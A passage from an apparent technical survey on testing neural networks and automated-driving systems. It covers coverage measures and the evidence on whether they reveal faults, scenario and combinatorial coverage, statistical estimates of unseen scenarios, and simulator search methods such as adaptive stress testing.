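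If both units ranged from 0 to 1 in training and each range is split into k = 10 sections, the two tests reach 4 of the 20 sections, or 20%. Reaching the first unit's section from 0.1 to 0.2 requires an x in the failure region, so any set of tests with full coverage will find the fault. With k = 5, the first unit's lowest section runs from 0 to 0.2, and x = −1 already reaches it because the unit outputs 0 there. Eight tests at ±0.3, ±0.5, ±0.7 and ±0.9 then give full coverage without exposing the fault.

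A larger k does not solve the problem in general, because the measure treats each unit separately. With k = 1,000, two units have 2,000 sections but a million combinations of sections, and a failure may occur only with one particular combination.

Boundary coverage and strong-activation coverage concern outputs outside the training range. Let U be the number of units that at least one test pushes above their highest training value, and L the number that a test pushes below their lowest. Then

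NBC = (U + L) / (2·|N|) and SNAC = U / |N|.

A ReLU unit that reached 0 in training can't go lower, so if every unit is like this, boundary coverage can't exceed 50%. In practice it is usually far lower. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) reports boundary coverage of at most 7% for five networks run on their standard test sets, which were very similar to the training data.

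Another measure adapts modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) from high-integrity software. MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition can change a decision by itself. For the rule "brake if there is a pedestrian and the distance is below 30 m", one pair of tests would differ only in whether there is a pedestrian, and another only in the distance. In the network version, each unit is a decision and the units in the layer before it are its conditions. A pair of tests covers a connection if one earlier unit changes, the other units in that layer do not, and the later unit changes too. For both the earlier and the later unit, a change can mean a change of sign or a large enough change of value, which gives four variants.

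In the two-unit network, when coverage is measured by changes of sign, the tests x = 0 and x = 1 cover the connection from the first unit to the output. No pair of tests can cover the other connection, because the output is always negative while the first unit is off. Coverage therefore stops at 50% with x = 0.1 still untested, and we can't tell from the percentage alone whether any test could raise it.

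Surprise adequacy compares each test input with the training data using activation traces. An input's activation trace is the list of every unit's output for that input. One version estimates how likely a test's trace is given the training traces, and another measures its distance from them. If the small network had trained only on x = 1 and x = −1, the training traces would be (1, 0) and (0, 1). The trace for x = 0.1 is (0.1, 0), which is 0.9 from the nearest training trace, so the input counts as surprising and a tester would have reason to try it. But if the training data had included many inputs near 0.1 with the wrong label, x = 0.1 would no longer be surprising, even though the network would still get it wrong.

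Surprise has no upper limit, so it isn't a coverage measure by itself. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) explains that the measure's inventors defined surprise coverage by setting lower and upper bounds, dividing the range between them into buckets and counting how many buckets the tests reached.

### What makes the figures rise

A coverage figure depends heavily on the settings used to measure it. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test*, measured coverage in ten image networks with 5 to 54 layers. In the deepest network, the same test pictures gave 99.95% neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.3 and 20.36% at 0.9. A requirement for "90% neuron coverage" therefore means little unless it also specifies the threshold.

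At low thresholds, full coverage is too easy to reach. Usman and colleagues reached 100% at t = 0 with 800 pictures of a single digit, so a tester who stopped at full coverage could have missed the other nine digits entirely. Most of the other measures were more useful in this experiment, because coverage was highest for 11 of the 14 combinations of measure and setting when the pictures included all ten digits.

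The researchers also planted a fault by training a network to read digits as 7 if a small white square appeared in the corner. The network then misread about 90% of the pictures with the square. When the researchers replaced up to 100 of 1,000 ordinary test pictures with pictures containing the square, coverage rose for only five of the 14 combinations. Neuron coverage and MC/DC did not rise at any setting. In an experiment with adversarial pictures, which an attacker has altered slightly to fool the network, coverage rose for ten of the 14 combinations.

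### Does coverage lead to failures?

*DeepXplore* is also the name of the search program that Pei and colleagues built around neuron coverage. It takes several networks trained for the same job and a picture that they all put in the same class c. It then alters the picture, by making it darker for example, to increase

Σ_{k≠j} F_k(x)[c] − λ₁·F_j(x)[c] + λ₂·f_n(x).

Here F_k(x)[c] is network k's confidence in class c, j is the network that the program tries to make disagree with the others, and f_n(x) is the output of a unit n that no test has activated yet. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the goals. Disagreement serves as the test oracle, since at least one network must be wrong. One steering network turned left on a picture of a bend but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version. Starting from 2,000 pictures, the program found between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements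 for each of three steering networks.

These results show that the search works, but not that coverage helps it. To test that, Pei and colleagues ran the program on handwritten digits three times with the coverage goal and three times without. The goal raised coverage by little more than one percentage point and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%. It also made the altered pictures 7% to 30% farther from the originals, which they counted as greater diversity. They argued, reasonably, that a few disagreements with different causes are more useful than many with the same cause. However, distance from the original is a poor measure of variety of causes, because darkening a picture further also increases the distance.

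Later studies were mostly negative. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 25 image networks and made 75 more by retraining them with adversarial pictures. They compared each network's coverage with estimates of its robustness, meaning how much an attacker must change a picture to change the network's answer. The rank correlation between neuron coverage and one such estimate was between −0.16 and −0.29. A correlation of −0.29 means that, if there are no ties, the network with higher coverage is less robust in about 65% of pairs. Retraining with pictures that raised coverage did not reliably improve robustness.

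The first of these results is weaker evidence against coverage than it may seem. Dong and colleagues compared different networks on the same test pictures, but a tester usually has one network and must choose between sets of tests.

Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) tested more directly whether pursuing coverage helps. They added a reward for activating more units to projected gradient descent, a method that alters a picture step by step in the direction that most increases the network's error. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) report in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* that the reward made the method worse at producing adversarial pictures.

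Yang and colleagues repeated and extended an earlier experiment with DeepHunter, a program that rotates, blurs or brightens pictures and uses coverage to guide its choice of tests. They collected altered pictures that a network misclassified, then retrained it on either the pictures that had raised coverage or those that had not. The retrained networks did not differ significantly on any of 11 quality measures. This is a fairer test of coverage, since both groups consisted of failures. But the p-values ranged from 0.079 to 0.487, so the experiment doesn't rule out a small benefit.

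The replication also found that gradient-based methods produced significantly more failures than DeepHunter, unsurprisingly, because they search for errors directly. But retraining on the failures from one kind of method did not fix those from the other, even when the researchers limited DeepHunter to simple changes such as brightness and contrast. A tester who used only gradient-based methods would therefore have missed some problems.

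### Counting faults, not failures

Counting failures can be misleading because many of them may have the same cause. If a detector misses reflective strips, a hundred pictures of strips give a hundred failures but reveal one fault. Programmers can usually trace failures in ordinary software to a faulty line, but a neural network has no such line. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) therefore estimated the number of faults by grouping similar errors.

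The researchers described each misclassified picture with 512 features from VGG-16, a separate image network, plus the correct label and the tested network's wrong answer. They compressed these descriptions, used an algorithm to find dense groups among them, and counted each group as one fault. They discarded the few pictures that belonged to no group. For one network that classifies small photographs, 2,880 misclassified training and test pictures gave 187 faults.

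To check the method, the researchers retrained this network with 85% of the pictures in each of the ten largest groups, one group at a time, and tested it on the rest. It correctly classified 67% of the remaining pictures in the same group and 28% of those in other groups. This supports the grouping, but imperfectly, because some groups may share causes or almost any retraining may correct some errors.

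They then drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 pictures, for each of six combinations of network and dataset. This gave 30 settings in which to check whether sets with higher coverage revealed more faults.

| Measure | Settings with a significant positive correlation with faults |
|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | 5 of 30 |
| Top-k coverage (units that were among the k most active in their layer) | 4 of 30 |
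| Surprise coverage, likelihood version | 3 of 30 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 of 30 |
| Boundary coverage | 2 of 30 |
| Strong-activation coverage | 2 of 30 |
| Surprise coverage, distance version | 0 of 30 |
| Geometric diversity of the pictures | 30 of 30 |

No coverage measure correlated consistently with faults. At the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce about 0.75 positive results in 30 independent settings, so two are weak evidence of a real correlation. The study has no results for the network version of MC/DC because the researchers could not get the available code to work reliably.

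These results also help explain why coverage measures looked better in earlier work. Researchers mostly validated them with adversarial pictures, and several studies found that the correlation between coverage and errors disappeared when the test set contained only natural pictures. Testers who want to know how a car will handle ordinary streets need evidence from natural pictures.

Geometric diversity measures how much the pictures in a set differ from one another, without using the tested network. It treats each picture's features as a vector and calculates the squared volume that the vectors span. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) give 1, while the more similar pair (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) gives only 0.01. Its correlations with the number of faults were consistent but modest, mostly around 0.3. It may have had an advantage, because the researchers used VGG-16 features both to measure diversity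 and to define the faults. To check for a related problem in two of the networks, they grouped all the test pictures, including the correctly classified ones, and found that sets covering more groups did not contain more faults. This is reassuring, but the diversity measure and the fault definition still rely on the same features.

### Newer measures and a more modest use

One reply to these results is that the early measures were too simple because they treated units separately. Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023), in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, instead followed paths through the network. They worked backwards from each answer to find the units in every layer that contributed most to it, then identified the paths most strongly associated with failed tests and altered pictures to activate the units on those paths in order. They reported a fault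 detection rate of 96.75%, compared with 89.90% for an earlier method that targeted single units. They also reported a positive correlation between coverage of critical paths and failed tests.

These results are better than those neuron coverage has produced, but they don't measure how well path coverage finds new weaknesses. The method needs known failures and selects paths for their association with them, so activating those paths again is likely to lead to more failures. This can help a developer investigate a known weakness, but it doesn't show that a test set with high path coverage would have found an unknown one.

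Another proposal, NLC, measures how the outputs of whole layers are distributed. Its inventors listed eight requirements for a good coverage measure and concluded that only NLC met them all. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* argues that NLC isn't a coverage measure, because its values have no upper bound and so can't be a proportion of anything. The review also criticises the evaluation, which compared NLC's ranking of test sets with an ad hoc ranking that the inventors treated as correct.

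Other recent work has not settled whether better measures find more faults. Li and colleagues studied how coverage varies with depth and settings but did not compare it with faults. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) applies the measures to language models.

A more modest defence of coverage is that it can help testers vary their tests, even if it can't show that they have tested enough. *TensorFuzz* (2018) applied this idea through fuzzing, in which a program makes many random changes to inputs and keeps the changed inputs that add coverage. The evidence for this defence is mixed. Usman and colleagues found that most coverage measures could distinguish a set of pictures of one digit from a set showing all ten. But when Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared coverage with geometric diversity in random sets of pictures, only 13 of 175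 correlations were positive and statistically significant. Coverage can probably expose a test set that omits whole categories, but it seems much less able to rank already varied sets by their diversity.

There is less evidence for networks that control vehicles. Usman and colleagues measured TinyTaxiNet, which estimates an aircraft's position and heading relative to the centre line of a runway from a picture of 8 by 16 pixels. A test set of 7,386 simulated pictures did not activate about 32% of its units, even at a threshold of 0. They suggested that the tests might not have covered the network's behaviour sufficiently, but did not check whether greater coverage would reveal any errors that the tests had missed. Some of the inactive units may be unnecessary, in which case no runway picture would activate them.

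A tester could try to find out by simulating the runway in different light or from different angles. However, a list of inactive units does not show which conditions to change, so the tester also needs to measure which external conditions the tests have covered.

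## How is coverage of operating conditions measured?

Testers can measure their coverage of operating conditions without looking inside the system under test. They list the variables that describe a situation, divide each into a few values, and count how many combinations of values their tests include. For the car and the pedestrian, the variables might include speed, distance, rain and light, with light divided into day, dusk, lit night and dark night.

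Ten variables with four values each have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 full combinations. Combinatorial coverage, or t-way coverage, counts combinations of only t variables at a time. Ten variables form 45 pairs, and each pair of variables has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, so there are 720 pairs of values to cover. Every test sets all ten variables and therefore exercises 45 of the 720 at once. If D_t is the set of t-way combinations in the tests and U_t is the set of all valid ones, then

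CC_t = |D_t| / |U_t|.

| t | Combinations to cover | Exercised by each test | Fewest tests that could cover all | Expected coverage after 100 random tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 720 | 45 | 16 | 99.8% |
| 3 | 7,680 | 120 | 64 | 79% |
| 4 | 53,760 | 210 | 256 | 32% |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 1 | 1,048,576 | 0.01% |

The minimum numbers of tests apply only if no combination repeats, which is rarely possible, so real test sets are often two or three times larger. The last column applies when the tester draws every value at random with equal probability. Depending on t, a tester could truthfully report almost complete coverage or almost none for the same 100 tests, so the tester should justify the choice of t.

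### How many conditions does a failure need?

The usual justification comes from ordinary software. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined 329 error reports from a NASA system that manages scientific data, and worked out how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each failure. They compared the results with earlier studies, including one of recalled medical devices in which 109 reports had enough detail to judge. Tests of all pairs of settings would have found 97% of those flaws, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions. In the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and no failure needed more than six.

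If every fault can be triggered by a combination of n or fewer conditions, testing all n-way combinations is about as good as testing everything, and it takes far fewer tests. Twenty variables with ten values each can be combined in 10²⁰ ways, but Kuhn and colleagues estimated that about 20,000 tests could cover all four-way combinations. The US standards agency NIST, where Kuhn worked, now recommends covering all four-way to six-way combinations, though NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* says this can't guarantee finding every defect.

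The rule probably does not carry over to learned systems. Using it requires testers to divide each variable's values into classes that the system treats alike, so that one test can stand for a whole class. A model that changes its answer when a picture shifts slightly violates this requirement, because testers would put both pictures in the same class. Kuhn and colleagues also warned that the method may work less well where failures depend on sequences of events, as they often do in driving. There is also reason to expect failures that need many conditions, because developers tend to use machine learning when the right answer depends on many features together.

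Some failures of learned systems, however, depend on a single variable. In the IIHS tests, the Honda never slowed for a dummy wearing reflective strips, whatever the light on the crosswalk. Low-strength coverage would find failures like this if clothing were one of the variables tested. The share of learned-system failures that are this simple is unknown, because the 2004 data include no learned systems. The closest case was an expert system that planned operations for NASA's Deep Space 1 probe. Testing all pairs of inputs found over 80% of the flaws in its plans but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces.

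### Comparing the tests with the training data

For a learned system, it matters which combinations were in the training data as well as which are in the tests. Erin Lanus, Laura Freeman and colleagues therefore proposed set-difference coverage, which is the share of the t-way combinations in one dataset B that are missing from another dataset A:

SDCC_t = |B_t \ A_t| / |B_t|.

Suppose the training pictures show dark coats at night and white coats by day. The test pictures show dark coats at night, white coats at night and dark coats by day. Both sets contain the same four values, but two of the three pairs in the test set are missing from the training set, so SDCC₂ is 2/3. A value of 0 means that every pair in the test set also appears in the training set, and 1 means that none does. A tester can choose a test set with a low value to check what the system should have learned, or one with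 a high value to check how well it generalises.

*Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) describes a classifier of aerial pictures of planes. Its performance fell when developers trained it on Southern California and used it in Northern California, but not when they did the reverse. The northern pictures covered 10% more of the southern pairs than the southern pictures covered of the northern ones. This fits the theory, but the comparison involves only two regions, which may differ in other ways too. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) gives more direct evidence from modified pictures of handwritten digits. The classifier did better on pictures whose combinations were all in the training data than on pictures with missing combinations.

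Lanus and Freeman warn that coverage figures can mislead if the list of variables leaves out an important one or includes irrelevant ones. To find out which variables matter, a developer can remove one combination of values from the training data, train a model from scratch, and test whether it does worse on pictures with that combination. For satellite pictures of aircraft, image resolution, type of landscape and hour of day affected both false alarms and misses. Season affected only misses, and the steepness of the camera angle affected neither. This is a good way to shorten a list of variables, but it requires many training runs and can't test a variable that nobody recorded.

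### Design domains and scenario catalogues

*SCOUT* (2025) defines scenario coverage as the degree to which a dataset includes all possible environmental conditions, behaviours and hazards in the operational design domain. Nobody has a complete list of these, so testers measure coverage against a catalogue of scenario types, such as a lane change or another car cutting in.

International standards support this approach. ISO 34502 sets out a framework for evaluating the safety of automated driving with scenarios. A related standard, ISO 34505, covers how to evaluate scenarios and turn them into test cases. The British Standards Institution (BSI) published it in June 2025 as *Road vehicles. Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, and says it includes criteria for how well test cases cover the requirements and the operational domain. Testers still have to decide how finely to divide the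 domain, because a catalogue with only two types, motorways and other roads, reaches full coverage after two tests.

Measured coverage depends on which features define the classes. In *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023) used a tree of features to sort 113,767 segments of simulated driving into classes. The segments covered over 90% of the classes in the pedestrian part of the tree, but only 26% of those in the full tree. That left 3,702 classes unseen, too many to analyse in detail. More driving would fill the gaps only slowly, because most segments repeat common situations. In another part of the tree, 15 of the 175 observed classes contained about three-quarters of all the segments.

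Another way to build a catalogue is to label recorded scenarios with tags. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) use tags to ask whether scenarios from real driving cover the design domain. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) object that tagging relies heavily on expert knowledge and can't detect a scenario that no tag describes.

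### Letting a network choose the variables

Testers can have a network learn the list from data instead of writing it by hand. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models* (Dola, 2023) describes one measure that works this way, called input distribution coverage. It uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each picture into a small set of numbers from which it can roughly rebuild the picture. For handwritten digits, the numbers may reflect features such as slant or stroke thickness.

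The method first discards test pictures that look too different from the training data. It compresses each remaining picture into a list of numbers, drops those that hardly vary between pictures, and divides the range of each of the others into intervals, often 20. It then calculates t-way coverage, which is the share of interval combinations, taken t numbers at a time, that appear in the test pictures. With ten useful numbers and t = 3, there are 120 × 20³ = 960,000 combinations, and the method excludes those that are too improbable. The tester chooses how much of the distribution to include, for example 95% for an ordinary system or 99.999% for a critical one.

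Dola reports that this coverage correlated positively with the number of inputs that revealed faults, and that it was more sensitive to variation in the tests than measures based on the network's units. Neuron coverage usually gives worse results. But the method can miss unusual coats in two ways. If few training pictures show them, the autoencoder is unlikely to use one of its numbers for them. And if a coat looks different enough, the filter discards the picture as invalid before it can count. The filter keeps meaningless pictures from inflating the score, but a tester should look through what it discards.

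Intervals also treat distance crudely. Two nearly identical tests count separately if they fall on either side of a boundary, while two quite different tests in the same interval count only once. Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Coverage Explorer*, avoid this with a score that places a bell curve of width σ over each test and measures the area under the highest curve at each point:

S = ∫ maxᵢ N(b; pᵢ, σ²) db,

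where pᵢ is the position of test i. In their example, tests at 20 and 60 on a scale from 0 to 100 score 2.0. A third test at 25 raises the score to 2.595 rather than 3, because it is close to the test at 20. The result corresponds to σ = 3. If σ were 6, the third test would add only about 0.32, so the score still depends on how similar the tester thinks two situations have to be to count as the same.

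### Does covering more conditions find more bugs?

Neelofar and Aleti (2024), in *Towards Reliable AI*, tested whether measures of this kind predict how many bugs a set of driving tests finds. They placed every scenario on a two-dimensional map, using the features that best separated failed scenarios from passed ones. They then calculated the total area the tests occupy on the map, its share of the possible area, and the area where failures outnumber passes.

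The two datasets contained 28,964 simulated scenarios for Apollo, Baidu's driving software, and 5,639 for a lane-keeping system. Each failed scenario counted as a bug, so many of the bugs may share a cause. The number of bugs correlated very strongly with the area of the failing regions in both datasets. Its correlation with the share of the possible area was moderate and not statistically significant, and its correlation with the total area was very weak.

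A tester can calculate the failing area only after finding the failures, which limits the usefulness of the strong result. The researchers' sampling also made a strong result more likely. They set the share of failures in each sample of 2,500 scenarios, from 5% to 75%, and a sample with 1,875 failures will almost inevitably have a larger failing area than one with 125. The failing area may still help a tester judge whether the known failures are varied or all alike. The coverage measures that a tester could use before finding any failures did not reliably predict bugs.

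The map also depends on the features used to build it. Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026) examined 6,122 lane-keeping tests in a follow-up, *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics*, and found that road shape and the car's movements together predicted the outcome better than either alone. They present this as a way to predict results without running the tests, but the car's movements are known only during or after a run.

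### Estimating what nobody has seen

Coverage of a catalogue can't show whether the catalogue is complete. Statistics can help if testers have a large log of real driving. In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) compared the problem to collecting football stickers. The coupon collector's problem is to work out how many random stickers someone must buy to get at least one of every kind.

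They imagined an unknown scenario type that makes up a share p of all situations. The probability that it appears at least once in n independent situations is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For this to reach τ, the log needs

n ≥ ln(1 − τ) / ln(1 − p).

With p = 0.001 and τ = 0.95, n is 2,995. Hauer and colleagues got 2,991 from a simulation that ran until each of 15 known, more common types had also appeared. In another of their examples, a type with p = 0.0001 has a probability of over 99% of appearing in a log of 50,000 situations. For p = 0.00001, the log would have to contain about 513,000 situations.

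Hauer and colleagues concluded from the log of 50,000 situations that, with 99% probability, no new type exists that makes up 0.01% or more of situations (p ≥ 0.0001). The calculation shows only that the log would very probably have included any given type that common. The log may also miss types that are common enough to matter. If a fleet meets 100 million situations a year, a type with p = 0.00001 occurs about 1,000 times.

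How much data this takes depends on how finely testers divide the scenarios. Roßberg and colleagues had a network sort recordings from German motorways into categories, then applied Hauer's simulation with p = 0.001 and τ = 0.95. They needed 3,853 recordings with 64 categories and 35,773 with 253, so the 9,841 recordings they used for training would be enough for 64 categories but far too few for 253. Part of the increase arises because the simulation continues until it finds rare categories that are already in the data. But finer categories are rarer, so a missing one is probably rarer too and takes longer to find. The researchers had also balanced the data so that left lane changes, right lane changes and staying in lane were about equally common, so the frequencies are not those of real traffic.

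The coupon-collector argument considers one missing type at a time, but there may be thousands of rare ones. A method that Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed estimates their combined probability. If N₁ of N logged situations belong to types that appear only once, then the probability that the next situation is of a new type is about

N₁ / N.

For example, if 50 of 10,000 logged situations belong to types seen only once, about 0.5% of future situations will be of new types. The estimate comes from comparing each logged situation with the other 9,999. Exactly 50 have a type that appears in none of the others, so 0.5% of the logged situations would have been new compared with the rest.

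Combining the two estimates gives a rough minimum for the number of unseen types. By the coupon-collector formula, a log of 10,000 situations has at least a 95% chance of including any given type that makes up more than about 0.03% of situations. If the unseen types are all rarer than that but together make up 0.5% of situations, there must be at least 17 of them. Neither estimate can be used to tell what the unseen types are or whether the car can handle them.

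Both assume that logged situations are independent and come from the same conditions as future ones. Hauer and colleagues point out that driving more in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal scenarios that are common in the mountains. Neighbouring situations on a single drive are also often related, which breaks the independence assumption. If a car passes a carnival procession and logs it as five situations in a row, that type no longer counts as seen only once, so the Good–Turing estimate is too low.

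### The coat that is not on the grid

The main objection to all these measures is that coverage depends on which variables the tester chooses. Suppose a tester divides speed and distance into ten values each and runs one test in each of the 100 cells, always with a pedestrian in dark clothing. Coverage is 100%, but if the tester then adds clothing as a third variable with five values, there are 500 cells and the same tests cover only 20% of them. Pairwise coverage falls only to 60%, because the tests still include every combination of speed and distance.

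The statistical estimates have the same problem. If the log has no field for clothing, a pedestrian in an unusual coat counts as one more pedestrian crossing at night, and the log may already contain thousands of those. The coat therefore does not raise the Good–Turing estimate.

Adding clothing to the list helps only if its values are specific enough. The Mazda in the IIHS tests slowed for a reflective jacket but not for reflective strips. A tester who used the single value "reflective" and tested only the jacket would have covered the cell and missed the worse failure. A separate value for strips is easy to add now, but few testers would have thought of it before seeing the results.

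The objection rules out treating a coverage percentage as proof of completeness, but coverage is still useful. An empty cell is a real gap, and the tester can tell from it which test to run next, which isn't possible with an inactive unit in a network. Coverage is also a fair way to compare two test sets over the same list of variables. Machine learning can help with the separate task of adding variables to the list.

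### What practitioners do about completeness

Developers of automated driving have no agreed way to decide when coverage is sufficient. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine experts from nine companies in six countries, and none reported an established method. The experts described combining requirements, coverage and performance measures with engineering experience, and said that time and money also limited how much they tested. Two said they check whether the car still behaves as expected as the mileage grows, which resembles an informal version of the statistical estimates. One of them found it hard to say how much road data would be enough. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited seven of the nine through existing contacts, but the experts' companies differed widely in size and location.

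In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) worked with 21 practitioners at one large car maker. Four of them proposed 12 research questions, six of them about completeness, and five practitioners rated the questions for importance. One of the two top-rated questions, at 4.4 out of 5, was how to argue that testing is complete for an end-to-end system, in which learned software turns sensor data directly into driving decisions. A question about which coverage measures define "enough testing" was rated 2.8.

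The researchers then searched for papers on the two top-rated questions. They selected 16 on testing end-to-end systems, all by generating critical scenarios, and only one on completeness. That paper uses real driving data to generate plausible variations of scenarios. The practitioners considered it highly relevant, but it left them without answers to basic questions, including what coverage to aim for, how much is achievable and how coverage relates to safety.

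One of the 16 papers describes a printed T-shirt designed to make a car drive unsafely near the pedestrian wearing it. The practitioners recognised the problem because they had seen ordinary clothing colours cause a system to miss pedestrians partly or entirely, for example when the clothes blended into the background.

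## How do search algorithms find failures in a simulator?

Search algorithms look for failures directly, whereas an empty cell in a coverage report shows a tester what to try next but not whether the system is likely to fail there. Researchers call this kind of search falsification, because a single failure disproves the claim that a system always meets its requirement. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) that falsification works on much larger systems than mathematical proof does, because it needs only a simulator, but that it generally can't prove that failures are absent.

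### Turning pass or fail into a number

If every run returned only "pass" or "fail", a search would have nothing to go on until it found its first failure. Testers therefore replace the verdict with a number that falls as the system gets closer to failing. For the car and the pedestrian, this can be the gap left when the car stops:

M = d − v·t − v²/(2a).

Suppose the speed v is 15 m/s, the delay t is 0.5 s and the braking rate a is 7 m/s². The gap M is then 16.4 m if the pedestrian steps out at a distance d of 40 m, and 6.4 m if d is 30 m. Both runs pass, but the gap is smaller at 30 m, so shorter distances are worth trying. No formula gives t for a learned detector, so the simulator has to measure the gap.

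Requirements that involve time need a little more work. Suppose the car must always be moving slower than 1 m/s when it is within 2 m of a pedestrian. Temporal logic is a formal language for such rules, and a standard method turns each rule into a robustness value, which is positive if the run obeys the rule and negative if it breaks it. At every moment, either the distance D must exceed 2 m or the speed V must be below 1 m/s. "Or" becomes the larger of the two margins, and "always" becomes the smallest value during the run:

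ρ = min over the run of max(D − 2, 1 − V).

With a delay of 0.5 s, the car never gets closer than 6.4 m to the pedestrian, so ρ is 4.4. With a delay of 0.85 s, it stops 1.2 m short of the pedestrian, but at one moment it is 1.37 m away and still moving at 1.63 m/s. Both margins are −0.63 at that moment, which is also the value of ρ, so the run fails.

The formula compares metres with metres per second, so the choice of units affects which runs look worst. Bak, Betz and colleagues (2021) argue in *Stress Testing Autonomous Racing Overtake Maneuvers with RRT* that robustness would also work poorly for racing cars, which have low robustness even when nothing is wrong because they drive close to the edge of the track.

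### Random, evolutionary and Bayesian search

Random sampling, which draws the parameter values at random for each run, is the baseline that any cleverer method should beat. If a tester lets v range from 5 to 20 m/s and d from 10 to 60 m, with the delay fixed at 0.5 s, about 19% of runs end in a collision, so random sampling finds one in about five runs on average. If only one run in 100,000 failed, it would need 100,000 runs on average.

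Evolutionary search keeps the most dangerous tests and combines them. Suppose it starts with four:

| Test | Speed v | Distance d | Gap M |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 m/s | 40 m | 27.9 m |
| B | 15 m/s | 30 m | 6.4 m |
| C | 18 m/s | 50 m | 17.9 m |
| D | 12 m/s | 20 m | 3.7 m |

The algorithm keeps B and D, which have the smallest gaps, and makes a new test with the speed from B and the distance from D. At 15 m/s and 20 m, M is −3.6 m, which means a collision. The algorithm also makes small random changes to the surviving tests, runs the changed tests and repeats the process. *Dynasto* (2026) applies this method to two cars on a motorway. Each test in its population is a complete starting set-up, including both cars' lanes, headings and speeds. The algorithm scales each value to a common range and rounds those that must be whole numbers, such as the lane.

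Bayesian optimisation suits simulations that take minutes or hours each. It fits a surrogate model, a fast learned model that predicts the gap for tests nobody has run and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. A common rule subtracts twice the uncertainty from the predicted gap and picks the test with the lowest value. If the model predicts a gap of 3 m for one test, with an uncertainty of 1 m, and 5 m for another, with an uncertainty of 4 m, the values are 1 m and −3 m, so the algorithm runs the second test. It then refits the model with the result and chooses again.

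A surrogate can also show which simulations to skip. Aliashrafi Jodat (2026), in *Advancing Cyber-Physical Systems Testing with Machine Learning*, describes an algorithm that puts an error range around each prediction. If the predicted gap is 8 m with an error of 3 m, the whole range is positive, so the algorithm records a pass without running the test. If the predicted gap is 2 m with the same error, the range includes collisions, so the algorithm runs the test in the simulator. This saves time but relies on the error estimate. A surrogate learns from nearby tests, so the algorithm can easily record a pass in a small failure region that none of those tests touched.

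### Adaptive stress testing

The algorithms described so far choose only the conditions at the start of a run. But a pedestrian can also speed up or hesitate during the run, and sensor noise changes from moment to moment. With ten options at each of 50 steps, there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences. Adaptive stress testing builds a sequence one step at a time. It also looks for the most likely failure, whereas the previous algorithms look for the worst one.

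The method treats the simulator as a decision process. At each step the simulation is in a state s, which includes the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian. An agent, separate from the system under test, chooses a disturbance x, such as a change in the pedestrian's walk or an error in the car's measurements. The car responds, the simulator calculates the next state, and the agent receives a reward. Over many runs, the agent uses reinforcement learning to learn which disturbances earn the highest total reward.

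A probability model p(x | s) describes how likely each disturbance is in each state. If E is the set of failure states and the run ends at step T, the objective is to

maximise p(x₀ | s₀) · p(x₁ | s₁) · … · p(x_{T−1} | s_{T−1}), subject to s_T ∈ E.

Lee and colleagues turned this into the reward

- R_E, which is zero or more, if the run ends in a failure
- −m if it ends without one, where m is the miss distance, such as the closest the car came to the pedestrian
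- log p(x | s) at every earlier step.

Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among paths that end in failure, the most likely one gets the highest total reward. The difference between R_E and −m must be large enough that an unlikely failure still gets a higher reward than an ordinary safe run. Otherwise the agent could maximize its reward by not altering the pedestrian's behavior.

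Suppose the pedestrian's acceleration follows a bell curve. The log-likelihood of an acceleration z standard deviations from the average is then a constant minus z²/2. One sudden movement with z = 3 lowers the total by 4.5, whereas three mild movements with z = 1 lower it by 1.5 altogether. If everything else is equal, a collision that involves the three mild movements is e³, or about 20, times as likely as one that involves the sudden movement.

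In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 mph. The agent controlled the pedestrians' accelerations and the errors in the car's measurements of their positions and speeds. The researchers replaced log p with −log(1 + z), with z generalised to several variables. This gives a penalty of 1.39 for the one sudden movement and 2.08 for the three mild ones together, which reverses the order in the example above. Whether a search returns the most likely failure therefore depends on details such as the penalty formula, as well as on the model of how pedestrians walk.

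One way to train the agent is Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of disturbance sequences. At each point in the tree, it follows the branch with the highest value of

Q + c·√(log N / n),

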